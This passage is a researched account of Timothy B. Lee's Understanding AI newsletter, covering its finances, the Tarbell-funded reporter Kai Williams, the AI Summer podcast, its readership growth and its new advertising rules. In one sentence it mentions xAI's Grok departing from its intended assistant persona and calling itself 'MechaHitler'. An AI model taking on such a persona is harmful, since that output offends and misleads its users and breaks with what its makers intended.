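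On the same day, Lee told his subscribers that the newsletter was "financially viable." *1,000 true fans* (Lee, 2024) takes its title from a 2008 blog post by Kevin Kelly, who argued that creative people no longer needed a record label, publisher or other large institution to make a career, because they could use the internet to find a modest number of devoted fans. The title suggests that Understanding AI had reached about 1,000 paying subscribers, though most of Lee's post is behind the paywall.

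At $75 a year, 1,000 subscribers would bring in $75,000. Substack would take $7,500, leaving Lee $67,500 before card fees and taxes. Monthly subscribers would bring in $96 each if they stayed all year, and anyone who joined at a discount would bring in less. Lee was charging a quarter less than Full Stack Economics' highest price, but 1,000 subscribers would still earn him more than his share under the original plan there, because he didn't have to split the money.

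## A second writer, a podcast and advertising, 2025 to 2026

At the start of 2025, Lee raised the price of Understanding AI from $75 to $77 a year, and from $8 to $8.50 a month. For one day he also sold annual subscriptions for $59. The sale had to attract about 31 percent more subscribers than the full price would have to bring in as much money. He promised in Understanding AI's *Today only* that he wouldn't offer readers a lower price that year. He also told them that much of his writing in 2025 would be for paying subscribers only. He had already given bigger discounts to a student and to a reader in India who couldn't afford the full price, and he invited others like them to email him with a price they considered fair.

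### Kai Williams and the Tarbell fellowship

In early 2025, Lee wrote in the Understanding AI post *Two opportunities to work with me in 2025* that the newsletter had so far been a "one-person operation," with occasional guest posts, and that too much was happening in AI for one person to cover. He wanted researchers to help him test language models more rigorously. He also wanted a second reporter, whom the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism would pay.

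The Tarbell Fellowship gives early-career journalists a 10-week course on covering AI, then places them at a publication for nine months with a stipend of up to $50,000. Most of the hosts it advertised, such as TIME and MIT Technology Review, were much bigger than Lee's newsletter. Lee probably did not have many more than 1,000 paying subscribers, so he would have struggled to pay a second reporter himself.

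The fellow was Kai Williams, whom Lee introduced in the Understanding AI post *Welcome Kai!*. Williams probably started around September 2025, when that year's placements began. He had a mathematics degree from Swarthmore College and had placed in the top 500 in the Putnam, an undergraduate math competition. He then spent a year improving his programming at the Recurse Center and studying AI safety at MATS, which trains researchers in the field. Williams offered readers video calls, as Lee had done when Alan Cole left Full Stack Economics, and they took every slot. He especially wanted to hear from people in schools and universities because Lee expected education to be a focus of Williams's reporting.

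Lee told readers that Tarbell's funders included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which believe AI poses an existential risk, meaning it could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. He quoted Tarbell's assurance that its fellows "maintain complete autonomy over their reporting." He didn't plan to change how he covered the subject, and he didn't expect existential risk to be a major focus for Williams.

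A funder can also influence coverage by choosing whom to pay, and Williams had come to journalism from AI safety research. Some of his work was close to that field. One of his articles, which he discussed with Lee on a podcast in February 2026, explained how chatbots depart from the "helpful assistant" character their makers intend, as xAI's Grok did when it called itself "MechaHitler." But that article is about how language models behave today, and readers can find it interesting without sharing the funders' fears.

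Williams stayed after the nine months ended, and in July 2026 he still described himself as a reporter at Understanding AI with Tarbell's support. Tarbell had said it was open to extending funding for up to 24 months, so Williams may have received an extension. But Lee wrote in June that the newsletter's revenue had to pay two salaries, which suggests that Tarbell was no longer covering all of Williams's pay.

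### AI Summer

Lee also started a podcast, AI Summer, in January 2025 with Dean Ball, who wrote the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional. They released seven episodes that month. Their guests included Ajeya Cotra, who directed Open Philanthropy's grants for research on catastrophic risks from AI, and Sam Hammond, a Trump-supporting economist who wanted the government to prepare for rapid progress.

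Ball left in April to become a senior policy adviser on AI in the Trump White House, as Lee announced in AI Summer's *Dean Ball is leaving the podcast* (2025). Ball spent four months at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he was the main staff author of America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy.

AI Summer released nothing more until the following February, when Lee welcomed Ball back in *Dean is back!* (2026). The two disagreed about coding agents, programs that write and run software for a user. Ball thought the agents were close to doing anything a person can do on a computer, if the user knew what to ask for. Lee pointed out that users still gave the agents crucial guidance and that the agents struggled to plan long projects.

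Ball's second stint lasted about a month. The last episode to name him came out on March 9 and was about the Pentagon's decision to declare the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In early April, Apple's podcast directory still credited *AI Summer* to Lee and Ball, but by June another directory credited it to Lee alone. In November, Lee called Ball a former co-host.

It isn't clear why Ball left the second time. In June he announced that he was joining OpenAI to build an AI policy team. That job would have been hard to combine with hosting an independent podcast about AI companies, but his last episode had come out three months earlier.

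Lee continued the podcast with guests, and sometimes with Williams. In March the author Ryan Avent came on to revisit their 2010 bet over whether self-driving cars would mean Avent's newborn daughter never needed a driver's license. Lee bet that she would need one and won $500. As a Cato adjunct scholar, he had expected regulation to be the big obstacle, but logistics and the huge variety of unusual situations on the road held Waymo back more.

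### Reporting from China and the road

By mid-2026 Understanding AI was publishing twice a week, according to Reletter, a newsletter directory. In late 2023, Lee had described his pace as two or three posts a month. Besides Williams, the contributors included James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor, and Sophia Tung, a YouTuber who had ridden in robotaxis in China and the United States.

In the spring, Lee joined a group of writers and researchers on a 10-day trip across China, where they visited several of the country's leading AI companies. At Moonshot AI's Beijing headquarters, he found a piano with a vinyl copy of "The Dark Side of the Moon" on it. One of the founders loved rock music, so the company had named its conference rooms after bands, and Lee's group met its researchers in "Radiohead." His main conclusion, in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, was that a shortage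 of computing power was holding Chinese AI back. He cited one estimate that OpenAI alone had about as much as the entire Chinese industry.

Self-driving cars remained a regular subject. In "Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos," Lee described how a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeway driving onto a freeway on a rainy morning. He also sat in a driverless car that the startup Tensor hoped to sell to American consumers the next year, and explained why owning a driverless car might not make sense.

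The articles about China and Tensor were for paying subscribers, as were three of the five most recent posts in Reletter's listing. Most of Lee's readers therefore couldn't read some of his most distinctive reporting in full.

### Growth and the March 2026 survey

Most of the readership figures for 2026 come from Lee's own posts. Understanding AI had around 190,000 readers in March. In late June, a commenter put the total at 273,000, and Lee corrected several of the commenter's other assumptions but not that number. The newsletter had more than 290,000 readers in August. By late November, its home page advertised "over 390,000 subscribers," more than double the March figure. That count must include free subscribers, because fewer than 1 percent of readers were paying in June.

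Lee didn't give a reason for the jump, but a survey he ran in March may help explain it. He published the results in Understanding AI (2026) to attract advertisers. Nearly half of the respondents had found the newsletter through a recommendation from Substack itself. Other newsletters on the platform had each brought in thousands of signups, including those of Nate Silver, Derek Thompson, Noah Smith, Matt Yglesias and Joey Politano, and the one by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology." Twitter and LinkedIn together accounted for 15 percent of respondents, and Ars Technica for about 4 percent. Lee's 2024 interview with Ben Thompson had brought in hundreds of people.

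The email list grew by about 83,000 between March and late June. If each of those newsletters had sent only thousands of people in total, none was likely to have sent that many in three months. Substack's own recommendations are the most likely explanation, but the survey can't confirm this because Lee ran it before most of the growth. If so, the feature did what Lee had hoped it would when he moved to Substack in 2022.

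The survey also gave Lee a description of his readers to show advertisers. A quarter of respondents were engineers, scientists, IT professionals or others doing technical work, and another 15 percent were founders, executives or managers. Twenty-seven percent were actively involved in developing or deploying AI systems. Nineteen percent controlled a technology budget at their company, and another 25 percent recommended or evaluated technology. About 7 percent controlled or influenced more than $1 million in spending. For budgets above $5 million, Lee gave a figure of 3 percent in one place and 4 percent in another.

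Just over 1,000 people, or about one in every 190 readers, chose to respond. People who work in AI probably had more reason to answer than people who had accepted a recommendation to subscribe and rarely opened the emails. The percentages describe Lee's most engaged readers better than the full audience an advertiser would pay to reach.

Respondents were most interested in language models, followed closely by technical deep dives, industry analysis and AI infrastructure. They were much less interested in self-driving cars, robotics and semiconductors. Lee wrote that he wouldn't give their preferences much weight. He thought self-driving cars could teach readers something about the problems facing AI labs, and he hoped a forthcoming series would interest them in robots.

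### Two salaries from less than $215,000

In June 2026, Lee announced that Understanding AI would start running ads. He said fewer than 1 percent of his readers were paying. An annual subscription now cost $79, and a commenter on Understanding AI (2026) used that price to estimate that the newsletter brought in around $215,000 a year. The commenter called this "not a bad number" and assumed Lee had other income too.

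The commenter's figure is a ceiling, because Lee replied that the true share was below 1 percent and that many subscribers had signed up at a discount. One percent of 273,000 readers is 2,730 people, who would pay $215,670 a year at the full annual price. After Substack's 10 percent, about $194,000 would be left to pay both Lee and Williams, or $97,000 each before card fees if they split it evenly. That fits Lee's statement that neither of them was making more than $100,000 a year from the newsletter. Lee had no other significant income, and he thought both could earn significantly more doing other work.

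Lee had called the newsletter "financially viable" in November 2024, when he worked alone, but he now wrote that it needed more revenue to be viable in the long term. The second salary is an obvious reason for the change. Williams's original nine months of Tarbell funding should have ended around the time Lee turned to ads, although Lee didn't connect the two.

It was still a big change of policy. As recently as November 2025, Lee said on his page about the newsletter that his goal was to be "100 percent reader-supported," although Tarbell was already paying for his second reporter. Lee had also earned a percentage of ticket sales from the Ride AI summit in April 2025 for promoting the event, recruiting speakers and interviewing people on stage. In a disclosure statement updated in January 2026, he said this made up less than 10 percent of his 2025 income and that he expected the newsletter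 to be his only source of income in 2026.

### The advertising rules and the readers' objections

Lee published five rules in Understanding AI's *Our advertising principles*. Every ad carries a label such as "advertisement" or "sponsor message." He doesn't accept sponsorship from companies he is likely to write about, such as Anthropic, Waymo and Nvidia. If a sponsor unexpectedly makes the news, he will disclose any sponsorship from the past year when he mentions the company. Sponsors have no say in topics or angles and can't read articles before publication, though they may sponsor coverage of a broad subject such as education or robotics. They also can't advertise on stories about their own industry or lobbying interests, so a company that builds data centers can't sponsor an article about data centers.

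The ban on ads from companies Lee covers costs him more revenue than the other rules, because it excludes many of the businesses with the best reason to want his readers. He offers advertisers an audience that buys technology for its employers, and many of the companies that want to reach those people now sell AI products. The ban also requires a lot of judgment, because he has to keep deciding which of these companies he is likely to write about.

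Some readers disliked the paywall more than the ads. The commenter who had estimated Lee's revenue argued that subscriptions put writers under constant pressure to publish, and that most people can't afford more than a few. The commenter also warned that as more articles go behind paywalls, the same small group of subscribers ends up reading and reinforcing one another. Lee partly agreed. He wrote that he would love Understanding AI to be "entirely ad-supported" but doubted that ads would bring in enough money.

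The commenter also suggested cutting the annual price to between $20 and $25. At $20, Lee would need almost 10,800 paying subscribers, about 4 percent of his readers, to reach the $215,670 ceiling. The commenter had no idea whether that was realistic. Another suggestion was to make everything free and live off consulting, as another Substack writer apparently did. Lee said he wanted to be a full-time journalist and would find it hard to stay independent of the companies he wrote about if he was also consulting.

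The sharpest objection to ads came from a novelist and former elite cyclist. The novelist argued that Substack doesn't make writers keep advertising separate from journalism, and compared this to cycling, where "if there's no drug testing, riders will dope." The novelist also predicted that Substack would soon force ads on every newsletter before selling itself to private equity or a tech giant. Lee replied that he would leave if that happened. Unlike a YouTuber, he could take his audience to another platform, such as Ghost or Beehiiv.

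Moving to Ghost addresses the worry about Substack's owners, but a writer there still has to police his own ethics. Lee acknowledged that many Substack writers had low ethical standards and said he hoped to earn readers' trust by setting high ones. He also asked for some empathy, noting that his three former employers in the news business had all laid people off in recent years and that journalists had mortgages to pay.

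Lee's disclosures are unusually thorough. His public list of income sources goes back to 2008 and includes even his earnings from Lyft. But his rules are self-imposed, and some cases are still borderline. In January 2026 he promised not to cover three companies while he owned their shares, including Shortwave, an email startup co-founded by his brother Andrew. Less than a year earlier, he had interviewed Andrew on AI Summer about how Shortwave used AI. He disclosed in the episode description that they were brothers, and he may not have made the promise yet.

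The podcast, *AI Summer*, also took sponsorship. On November 6, 2026, Lee's notes for an interview with the journalist Kevin Roose included a sponsored message from the 80,000 Hours podcast, which covers careers in AI. Lee told listeners that the 80,000 Hours hosts believed the world was on the verge of an AI-driven transformation, and that they had interviewed Ball, Cotra and another of his former guests. He labeled the sponsorship clearly, but the sponsor had a strong view on the subject of the episode. Roose believed that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, had already arrived and that the labs were close to automating their own research. Lee was more skeptical, arguing that automating one part of a process usually moves the bottleneck elsewhere, and he expected the transition to take years rather than months.
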